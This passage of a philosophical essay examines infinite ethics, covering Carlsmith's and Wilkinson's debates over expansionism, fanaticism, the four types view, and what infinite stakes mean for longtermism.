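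Expansionism therefore justifies the move no matter how much misery it causes, provided the amount is finite. Suppose the move also creates a million hellish worlds, each as bad as a thousand utopias are good. The extra utopias make up for them at a distance of about 90 billion units, and the rearranged world is better at every greater distance. But the people in the utopias gain nothing from the move and don't even notice it, while the people in the hellish worlds have every reason to object.

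An expansionist could reply that the new line looks just like one with utopias added, and that adding endless utopias might well be worth a finite number of hells. But in Carlsmith's case nobody added any utopias, and the reply will convince only someone who already thinks the pattern matters more than what happened to the people in it.

A commenter under *On infinite ethics* on the Effective Altruism Forum replied differently, arguing that if the universe is much the same everywhere on a large enough scale, pulling planets together in one place leaves more empty space elsewhere, and a larger measuring region would show no gain. This is right for local moves, but Carlsmith's example requires planets to move ever greater distances, so the thousandth has to travel 1,000 units and the millionth a million. No one will ever face this choice, so the example is better evidence about whether expansionism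 is true in principle than about whether it would mislead anyone in practice.

Askell's islands raise the same problem without hells. There are three endless groups of people, living four to an island on an endless chain of islands. The islands are either all Balmy, with three happy people on each, or all Blustery, with three sad people on each. One way to fill them in is this:

| | x-people | y-people | z-people | Each island |
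|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balmy | happy | sad | sad | three x-people, one y or z |
| Blustery | happy | happy | sad | three z-people, one x or y |

The groups are infinite, so the same people can all live in both worlds. If a happy person counts as 1 and a sad person as −1, each Balmy island is worth 2 and each Blustery island −2. Balmy's lead grows by 4 with each island, so expansionism ranks it higher. But Blustery is better for every y-person and worse for nobody, so this ranking violates Pareto over people. It also violates Agent-neutrality, because the happy people in one world can be paired with the happy people in the other, and the sad with the sad. Carlsmith had hoped to keep at least one of the two principles.

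### Wilkinson's case for putting regions first

Wilkinson accepts that expansionism sometimes ranks one world below another even though it is better for some people and worse for none, but he argues that the alternative is worse. In his example "Firing Line", infinitely many people stand in a row, and you must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed. Surely losing every second person is worse. But if Pareto applies to people, and people could have stood elsewhere in the line, then the two outcomes are incomparable, by an argument adapted from Askell's theorem. Wilkinson thinks we face something like this choice whenever we affect infinitely many future people, so he gives up Pareto over people and keeps it for regions of space-time.

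Wilkinson also denies that this makes the theory partial. He tests impartiality with Finite Anonymity, which holds that swapping welfare among any finite number of locations leaves a world exactly as good. Expansionism passes this test, but discounting value by its distance from the decision-maker fails because it favours neighbours over strangers. Allowing infinitely many swaps would bring back the conflict with Pareto. Wilkinson adds that his rule agrees with Pareto over people as long as only finitely many of them change places, though the planet and island cases both involve moving infinitely many.

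His standard for a theory is that it must never leave an actual agent without an answer, however many exotic cases it leaves open. The simple rule fails this standard in three examples of his own:

- **Christmas.** A family that will exist forever moves house, so every future Christmas happens at a new address. Counting from a point near the old house, one reaches each lost Christmas just before the one that replaces it, so the difference alternates between −1 and 0. From a point near the new house it alternates between 1 and 0.
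- **Public Holiday.** A queen can start an annual holiday now or half a year later. Waiting makes the first holiday slightly better, by 0.01. The difference ends up alternating between −0.99 and 0.01.
- **Writing or Netflix.** If Rita finishes a paper instead of watching television, she will save k lives. Her choice will also change who is born, forever, in ways that are as likely to be good as bad. The difference starts at k and then wanders at random. With probability 1, it returns to zero again and again, however large k is.

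Wilkinson addresses this by plotting the difference against the size of the region and measuring the area under the graph. If the area grows from every starting point without limit in one world's favour, that world is better. If it stays within bounds, the worlds are equally good.

This works for the queen. Each year contributes half a year at −0.99 and half a year at 0.01, for an area of −0.49, so she should start the holiday now. If waiting improved the first holiday by 0.5, the two halves would cancel and the options would be equally good. Delaying by half a year is therefore as bad as losing half a holiday, which seems sensible.

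Wilkinson is wrong about the other two cases. In the Christmas case, the gaps between reaching the old address and the new one have no finite total, although he writes that they shrink fast enough to have one. Suppose the old house is 1 unit of distance from the starting point and the new one is 2. On his own measure of distance, the gap in year t is then about 1.5/t, and these gaps add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Staying is therefore better from points nearer the old house and moving is better from points nearer the new one, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. This failure is fairly harmless, because even the simple rule would favour moving if it also saved five lives.

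Rita's case is more serious. Wilkinson argues that because the area under a random walk eventually leaves any fixed range, it must go to plus or minus infinity. That doesn't follow, because the area can also leave every range by swinging ever more widely in both directions, as it does when the walk is symmetric. At any late stage the area is about as likely to be positive as negative, and the early steps, including the k lives, matter less and less. So the stronger rule almost certainly leaves Rita's two outcomes incomparable, which is Wilkinson's own objection to theories that put people first.

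Rita can still get an answer if she compares lotteries instead of outcomes. Good and bad surprises are equally likely, so the expected difference at every future location is zero. That leaves only the k lives, so she should write. But this answer relies on comparing expected welfare location by location, or on some better method that agrees with it here. A theory that puts people first might reach the same answer, if every possible future person has the same prospects whichever option Rita chooses. Wilkinson's best argument is therefore Firing Line, where nothing is random and the intuition is strong.

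### When locations don't line up

A growing region has to cover both space and time, and nothing determines how many metres count as much as a day. Wilkinson acknowledges that there are many ways to combine them. The choice matters in the zone of suffering, where one more person in an endless line becomes permanently sad each day. About three quarters of the life inside the region is happy if it takes in two more people for each extra day it covers, but about three quarters is sad if it takes in one more person for every two extra days.

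Relativity complicates expansionism because observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances and durations. They agree on a measure of separation that combines the two, but the points within a given separation of here and now form an unbounded region, so the sum inside it may be infinite. The 2020 paper sets this problem aside by assuming a simpler geometry. Wilkinson (2022) answered the objection that aggregative theories fail in a relativistic universe by arguing that they can be modified to fit the physics.

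Another difficult case involves two stretches of space infinitely far apart. In one world, everyone in the first stretch is at 2 and everyone in the second is at 1. In the other world, everyone is at 1 except for one person in the second stretch, who is at 2. The first world seems clearly better, but a region that starts at that person never reaches the first stretch. Another commenter on *On infinite ethics* suggested starting one region in each stretch and enlarging them in turn, which gives the right answer here. But with infinitely many stretches, one has to visit them in some order, and the commenter conceded that the later ones would count for far less.

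Carlsmith expects the biggest trouble from worlds whose space-times don't match at all. One world might contain a single immortal man whose daily welfare levels are …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Another might last only one day but contain an endless line of people with those same welfare levels. Different ways of matching his days with these people lead to different verdicts, and matching a two-dimensional space-time with a four-dimensional one looks even more arbitrary.

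The problem spreads to lotteries. Let A and B be two space-times that can't be matched:

| | 99% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 5 | A, everyone at −1 | B, everyone at 2 |
| Lottery 6 | A, everyone at 2 | B, everyone at −1 |

Whether lottery 6 beats lottery 5 depends on how many B-locations we count for each A-location. Lottery 6 looks better because in expectation it gains 2.97 at each location in A and loses only 0.03 at each location in B, but both the gains and the losses add up to infinity. Lottery 6 wins if we count fewer than 99 B-locations for each A-location, and lottery 5 wins if we count more. Making B less likely changes this threshold but doesn't remove it.

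Wilkinson answers that the outcomes of a real choice always share a past. We can identify a future position by its distance from past events, such as the signing of Magna Carta, and so find the same position in both worlds. Carlsmith replies that we should also be unsure which space-time we live in, and that our descendants might create baby universes with no natural match to ours.

Uncertainty about which space-time we live in seems manageable in most cases. If donating is better than not donating in both space-time A and space-time B, we can prefer it without comparing A with B. A problem arises only when one option is better in one space-time and worse in the other, as with lotteries 5 and 6. Baby universes are harder, because someone choosing which kind to create would have to compare the two space-times directly.

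### Averages, hyperreals and simplicity

Despite all this, Carlsmith calls expansionism "probably my current favorite". The other theories he considers show why.

One could score a world by the limit of its average welfare as people are counted one at a time. The world of 2s then scores 2 and the world of 1s scores 1, and these scores are enough to rank lotteries. But averages, like totals, depend on the order of counting. With infinitely many people at 2 and infinitely many at −1, the average approaches 1/2 if we alternate between them and −1/4 if we count three −1s for each 2. Counting people by their order in space-time would settle the order, but it would bring back the problem with spacing.

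Bostrom's proposal uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. Adding 1 to an infinite hyperreal makes it larger, so small benefits count again, and one can multiply hyperreals by probabilities. To get a world's value from its sequence of running totals, one has to choose an *ultrafilter*, a rule for which infinite sets of positions in the sequence are decisive. For the world <1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …>, the running totals cycle through 1, −1 and 0. Every ultrafilter of the relevant kind makes exactly one of these three repeating positions decisive, so the world is worth 1, −1 or 0. Nothing about the world favours one choice, and rearranging the terms can also change the answer.

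The third idea circulates informally in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Carlsmith could find no full write-up of it. It weights each location by the length of the shortest computer program that can pick it out, with shorter programs giving more weight, so that the weights of infinitely many locations have a finite sum. For example, in an endless row of rooms numbered in binary from 0, the first two rooms have weight 1/4 each, the next two have 1/8 each, and all the later rooms share the remaining 1/4. (The essay's formula gives the three-digit rooms 1/16 each, and continuing it makes the total infinite. Giving them 1/32 each, and dividing by four again for each further digit, keeps the total at 1.) If each of the first four rooms holds a happy person at 1 and each of the others holds a suffering person at −1, the score is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so four happy people outweigh infinitely many suffering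 people.

A commenter on LessWrong thought Carlsmith had dismissed this view unfairly. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands tails. You would obviously rather suffer if it takes more than 100 tosses than if it takes fewer than 100, even though the first case covers infinitely many possible outcomes and the second only 99. Counting outcomes is the wrong approach here, and the commenter suspected that counting people is a similar mistake, since the count depends on where we draw the boundaries between them.

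Another commenter replied that we discount the long runs because they are improbable, whereas everyone in Carlsmith's rooms exists. A further reply was that equal weights aren't available for an infinite set, so some unequal weighting may be the best we can do. This is a fair point about infinite worlds, but equal weights are available when only four people exist, and the view still weights them unequally. Under the weights above, moving four happy people from rooms 100–103 to rooms 0–3 makes the world 1,536 times as good.

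## Infinite fanaticism, and what Carlsmith concludes

Someone who accepts that infinite stakes matter may end up caring about nothing else. In ethics, fanaticism means accepting an enormous, certain loss for a tiny chance of something good enough. An infinite fanatic will accept any finite loss for any chance of an infinite good.

*On infinite ethics* illustrates this with two buttons. The world is finite, everyone in it is miserable, and you may press one button once. The blue button is certain to create a vast utopia that lasts for trillions of years and then ends. The red button has a one in Graham's number chance of creating a utopia that lasts forever. (Graham's number has too many digits to fit in the observable universe.) Only red has infinite expected value, so the fanatic presses red. Carlsmith objects that even if you could keep pressing red for trillions upon trillions of years,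 you would almost certainly never get the utopia.

Someone who is fanatical only about finite goods still has to do some arithmetic. A chance p of saving N lives is worth p × N lives, so if the chance turns out to be a million times smaller, the prize has to be a million times larger to be worth as much. The infinite fanatic doesn't need to do this. She still presses the red button if the chance was overestimated by a factor of Graham's number, or if the button also tortures a zillion kittens. If she cares only about amounts of happiness, she presses it even if the prize is a single barely conscious, slightly happy lizard floating in space for eternity.

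The finite fanatic can also say that she never faces such choices, though Carlsmith doubts this. The infinite fanatic can't give this reply, because she should always have some non-zero credence in an infinite payoff. The same reasoning makes the expected height of a tree infinite, and Carlsmith notes that everybody ignores this.

### The case for pressing red

Few people would press red, but it is hard to find the mistake in the reasoning. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain or have a 99% chance of saving 10,000. The gamble looks better. Now suppose you can multiply the number of people by ten again if you also multiply your chance by 0.99 again. That trade looks good too, and so does the next. After 1,000 trades, your chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000, and after 5,000 it is below 1 in 10^21. If every trade is an improvement and Transitivity holds, the last gamble is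 better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism requires more than refusing attractive trades. Non-fanatics must also either rank pairs of lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must depend on remote events that no option affects, including events in ancient Egypt. And they must often reject a ranking that they know they would accept if they learned more.

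The two usual ways of avoiding fanaticism show how some of these problems arise. One is to ignore any chance below a threshold, say one in a trillion. We would then ignore a chance of ending all disease if it fell just below the threshold, but give full weight to a chance of curing one headache if it fell just above. The other is to put a cap on value, so that extra happy lives add less and less as the total approaches the cap. How much we should risk for people today would then depend on how many happy lives there have already been anywhere, including in ancient Egypt.

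In the podcast interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith pointed out that the second option, a bounded utility function, avoids fanaticism but not the impossibility results. If the cap applies to the world's total, infinitarian paralysis also returns, because one more happy life adds nothing when there are already infinitely many.

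Wilkinson's argument is about large finite prizes, but it extends to infinite ones. If some finite number of happy lives is worth gambling for at a given chance, so is an infinite number, which is at least as good. The lizard case also requires the premise that enough barely conscious contentment outweighs any finite utopia, which one could reject while accepting all of Wilkinson's principles.

In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends fanaticism, with the example that a one in googolplex chance of creating infinitely many happy people is better than a guarantee of creating 10,000. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) The essay's thesis is that we should act as fanaticism recommends even if we are unsure which theory of risk is right. The natural argument for this is that we should give more weight to theories on which more is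 at stake, and only the fanatic's theory makes the stakes infinite. But this way of weighing theories is itself fanatical, since it lets a tiny credence in one theory override a large credence in its rivals, so someone who ignores tiny chances has no reason to accept it.

Carlsmith doesn't try to refute fanaticism. He expects that whatever response is right for the finite kind will also work for the infinite kind. He also notes that many religious people have long put heaven and hell above everything on earth. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he added that people should be wary of assuming they care infinitely about infinite things, because they may not act as if they do.

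### The four types view

Carlsmith's main point is that fanaticism "doesn't help very much". A fanatic still has to choose between infinite outcomes, and multiplying values by probabilities doesn't even give her a reason to prefer a 90% chance of an infinite utopia to a 1% chance, since both have infinite expected value. If she also believes in acausal influence, she faces this problem even when deciding whether a donation is worth a papercut.

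One obvious repair is to compare the probabilities directly. Carlsmith develops this into a view he calls "four types", which he considers the closest to the spirit of hardcore hedonistic utilitarianism. He knows of nobody who holds it, though Bostrom discusses a similar rule. On this view, only the amounts of pleasure and pain matter, and there are four types of world. Positive infinities contain infinite pleasure and finite pain, and negative infinities contain the reverse. Mixed infinities contain infinite amounts of both, and finite worlds contain finite amounts of both. The rule is to maximize the probability of a positive infinity minus the probability of a negative one.

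| World | What it contains | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Infinitely many people in painless bliss forever | Positive |
| Infinite Lizard | One barely conscious, slightly happy lizard forever | Positive |
| Heaven + Speck | Infinitely many people in bliss forever, each of whom once gets a speck in the eye | Mixed |
| Hell + Lollypop | Infinitely many people tortured forever, each of whom once licks a lollypop | Mixed |
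| Infinite Speck | Infinitely many barely conscious mice, each of which feels one speck and painlessly vanishes | Negative |
| Hell | Infinitely many people tortured forever | Negative |

Each speck is trivial, but infinitely many people get one, so Heaven + Speck contains infinite pain. It therefore scores 0 − 0 = 0, and so does Hell + Lollypop. A lottery with a one in Graham's number chance of Infinite Lizard, and Hell + Lollypop otherwise, scores one divided by Graham's number, which is above 0. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore give up Heaven + Speck for a lottery that almost certainly yields Hell + Lollypop.

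Other versions of the view have their own problems. If mixed worlds are worth exactly 0, a finite world in which one man eats a sandwich and dies is better than Heaven + Speck. If mixed worlds are instead incomparable with every other world, the lottery is permitted but not required, but so is swapping Heaven for Hell + Lollypop, and Hell + Lollypop for Hell.

Carlsmith thinks the view also fails on its own terms. It ranks Infinite Lizard above Heaven + Speck because one can match the lizard's happiness with all the happiness in Heaven + Speck, which leaves the specks as a pure loss. But one can just as well match the lizard's happiness with everyone's first few moments in heaven. Those moments are enough to outweigh the specks, and everyone still has endless bliss to come.

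Suppose a day of bliss is worth 10 and a speck −1. If we set each person's speck against that person's first day, every speck is outweighed and infinitely many days are left over. But we can also set eleven specks, from eleven different people, against a single day. Because there are infinitely many of both, we can use up every speck and every day this way, and each group adds up to −1. If only amounts matter, neither grouping is better than the other. The first grouping seems right because it keeps each person's pleasures and pains together, but someone who holds the four types view has given up that reason.

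### Larger infinities

All the infinite worlds discussed so far have been countable. The real numbers can't be paired off with the whole numbers, so a world with one person for every real number would have a larger infinite population. There is also no largest infinity, because the collection of all subsets of a set is always larger than the set itself (a set of three things has eight subsets), and one can repeat this step forever.

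This is awkward for the fanatic, who has no obvious reason to care only about the smallest infinity. If any chance of an infinite good outweighs everything finite, it seems that any chance of a larger infinity should outweigh every smaller one, and there is no largest infinity to aim for. Carlsmith also expects larger infinities to break whatever principles work for countable worlds. Expansionism, for example, adds up the value inside a growing region of space-time. If we divide ordinary space-time into countably many bounded regions and place uncountably many people in it, at least one region must contain uncountably many of them, so the sum could be infinite or undefined from the start.

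In the interview, Carlsmith was less sure that ethics has to cover worlds with a person for every real number. He knew of no serious hypothesis on which such worlds exist, whereas some cosmologists do propose countably infinite populations. Most people can give this reply, but a fanatic who thinks every non-zero credence counts cannot.

### The end of the utilitarian dream

A utilitarian friend of Carlsmith's once cut off an objection by saying, "I bite all the bullets." Carlsmith uses the phrase "utilitarian dream" for the hope behind this remark, that a few simple ideas, such as maximizing expected value and adding up pleasure and pain, will answer every moral question. On this view, the answers may be shocking, but accepting them always brings more expected pleasure. Even people who reject utilitarianism can come to see it as the default, a tidy theory to fall back on when their own needs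 yet another exception.

Carlsmith argues that infinite ethics ends this dream. The utilitarian may be willing to care only about infinities, but she can no longer decide what to do by the rule "add up the pleasure and subtract the pain." She has to choose which attractive principles to give up and accept a theory with gaps, as her opponents do. He thinks that if utilitarians must eventually give up the dream, it should lose its appeal now.

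This is a good argument against people who believe utilitarianism because it covers every case, but it has much less force against those who believe it because it gives the best answers in finite cases. Carlsmith allows that the right theory may look very much like utilitarianism in those cases. Wiblin suggested in the interview that utilitarians who had hoped to make no compromises will have to make at least three or four, while other people argue over whether to make seven or fourteen. If that is right, utilitarians can no longer claim special status for avoiding compromises, but they may still have the simplest theory.

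Infinite ethics is also a problem for everybody else. A virtue ethicist or a deontologist (someone who believes in duties that don't depend only on consequences) must be able to choose between Heaven + Speck and Hell + Lollypop, and to decide how to act when there is some chance of infinite effects. Wiblin asked whether an extremely narrow ethics, whose only rule was to eat enough, would avoid the problem. Carlsmith replied that it would in a sense, but only by giving no guidance in most cases.

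Tarsney and Wilkinson consider four more serious ways out, and think each has greater drawbacks than extending totalism:

- Discounting future welfare. At 1% a year, an endless stream of 1s is worth only 100. But this doesn't help if infinitely many people are alive this year, so we might have to discount for distance in space as well.
- Giving the impartial value of outcomes little or no role in deciding what to do.
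- Counting only those who will exist whatever we choose.
- Ignoring very small probabilities.

Carlsmith also thinks infinities put particular pressure on the view that the arrangement of value is irrelevant, which many moral philosophers hold, especially utilitarians. On this view, it doesn't matter where or when people live, and some think it doesn't matter whose life an experience belongs to. Ignoring all this leaves too little to compare in infinite worlds. For example, Heaven + Speck and Hell + Lollypop contain the same infinite amounts of pleasure and pain, but differ because every life goes well in the first and terribly in the second. Expansionists bring back space-time for a similar reason, since it gives locations a natural order.

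A standard argument for longtermism assumes that location in time is morally irrelevant. Expansionists reject that assumption in its general form, but they don't conclude that people matter more if they live nearer to us, which is the claim longtermists most need to deny.

### Why he doesn't infer nihilism

Some people take these difficulties as evidence that there are no objective moral facts. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in his dissertation, moral realism, the view that such facts exist, is less likely to be true if morality lacks some property, such as simplicity or completeness, and infinite ethics suggests that morality does lack it.

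Carlsmith accepts the second premise for several such properties but finds the first weaker, because realism doesn't imply that moral facts are simple. A realist might expect simplicity by analogy with physics, or expect intuitions that track real facts to agree with one another. But the intuitions could be unreliable. Intuitive principles about sets turned out to be contradictory too, and most mathematicians responded by revising the principles.

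Carlsmith is inclined to reject realism, but he thinks we would still have to make the choices. Ignoring infinities, like staying home on election day, leaves the result to other forces. In the interview he said, "Philosophy has broken, but life has not broken." He thinks you should doubt any theory that implies lunch or nuclear war doesn't matter.

### What to do now

Carlsmith's practical advice is to help humanity reach a wise and capable future and let our successors deal with infinities. They will probably understand the ethics and the physics far better than we do, and be better at carrying out any infinite project they judge worthwhile. He is wary of drastic action now, such as quitting a job in biosecurity to help humanity break out of a simulation, or converting to Catholicism because it seems slightly more likely to be true than other religions.

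In the dissertation's conclusion, Carlsmith distinguished "welfare longtermism", which focuses on the well-being of future people, from "wisdom longtermism", which values the future for the understanding we hope it will bring. In his introductory note to the dissertation, he wrote that he had left out quite a bit that could be said in defence of longtermism, and that the case for the wisdom version seemed more robust to such strange considerations. In the interview, he described the welfare of future people as a lower bound on what is at stake.

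The two kinds of longtermism can lead to different choices. Suppose we can have one galaxy for certain or a 0.00001% chance of a billion galaxies. The gamble is worth 100 galaxies in expectation, so a simple totalist takes it. But someone who mainly wants a civilisation capable of answering these questions may refuse it because one galaxy is enough for that.

Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous argument for his advice. Without a theory of infinite lotteries, he can't show that reaching a wise future is better than, for example, converting as many people as possible to whichever religion promises the largest infinite heaven. He also finds it a little suspicious that the advice looks so good on ordinary grounds. The advice could also fail, because there may be no wiser successors if we live in a simulation or if nearly all civilisations at our stage die out, and a civilisation that survives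 won't necessarily become wise. So he would have a few people check whether any of these questions are urgent. When someone proposes acting on one of them now, he asks whether that seems actively better than leaving it to future people.

This is sensible, but it relies on ordinary judgement about what is likely to go well, and not on any result in infinite ethics.

### Whether longtermists can ignore infinities

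Tarsney and Wilkinson think the standard, welfare-based case for longtermism is stronger than this suggests. They rely on a modest principle for comparing two options, which is consistent with every proposal they know of for ranking infinite lotteries. For each location and each possible level of welfare, they subtract the probability of that level at that location under the second option from its probability under the first. They multiply each difference by the level of welfare and add up the results. If the sum is positive regardless of the order in which the terms are added, the first option is better.

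In one of their examples, two options give everyone the same chances except at three locations. Expected welfare at those three totals 3 under one option and 2 under the other, so the first is better, and nobody else affects the comparison. This works even if the choice changes what actually happens to infinitely many people, provided it doesn't change any of their chances. So the usual arguments for longtermism still hold if we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe.

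Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge that the hard cases may be the ones longtermists care about, because humanity, if it survives, might build baby universes with infinitely many people. If all those people would have good lives, raising the probability that they exist from 50% to 51% is an infinite improvement. Tarsney and Wilkinson think anyone who extends totalism in its original spirit should be fanatical about such improvements. Nearly all of these improvements lie in the far future, so they would strengthen the case for longtermism.

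But if the new population would include infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the sum depends on the order of the terms and the principle gives no answer. It also gives no answer when a choice shifts the odds between an infinite society where people's welfare alternates between 2 and 6 and a more equal one where it alternates between 3 and 4. If most real choices about the long-term future were like this, Tarsney and Wilkinson think we would plausibly have good reason to abandon totalism. They hope the right theory will avoid this, but admit nobody has found it yet.

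How far they answer Carlsmith depends mostly on decision theory. His best guess is that some acausal decision theory is correct, so for him almost any choice could have infinite stakes. For someone who thinks only causal effects count, ordinary decisions such as what to eat for breakfast probably have finite stakes, and the problem is limited to choices that affect humanity's long-term future.
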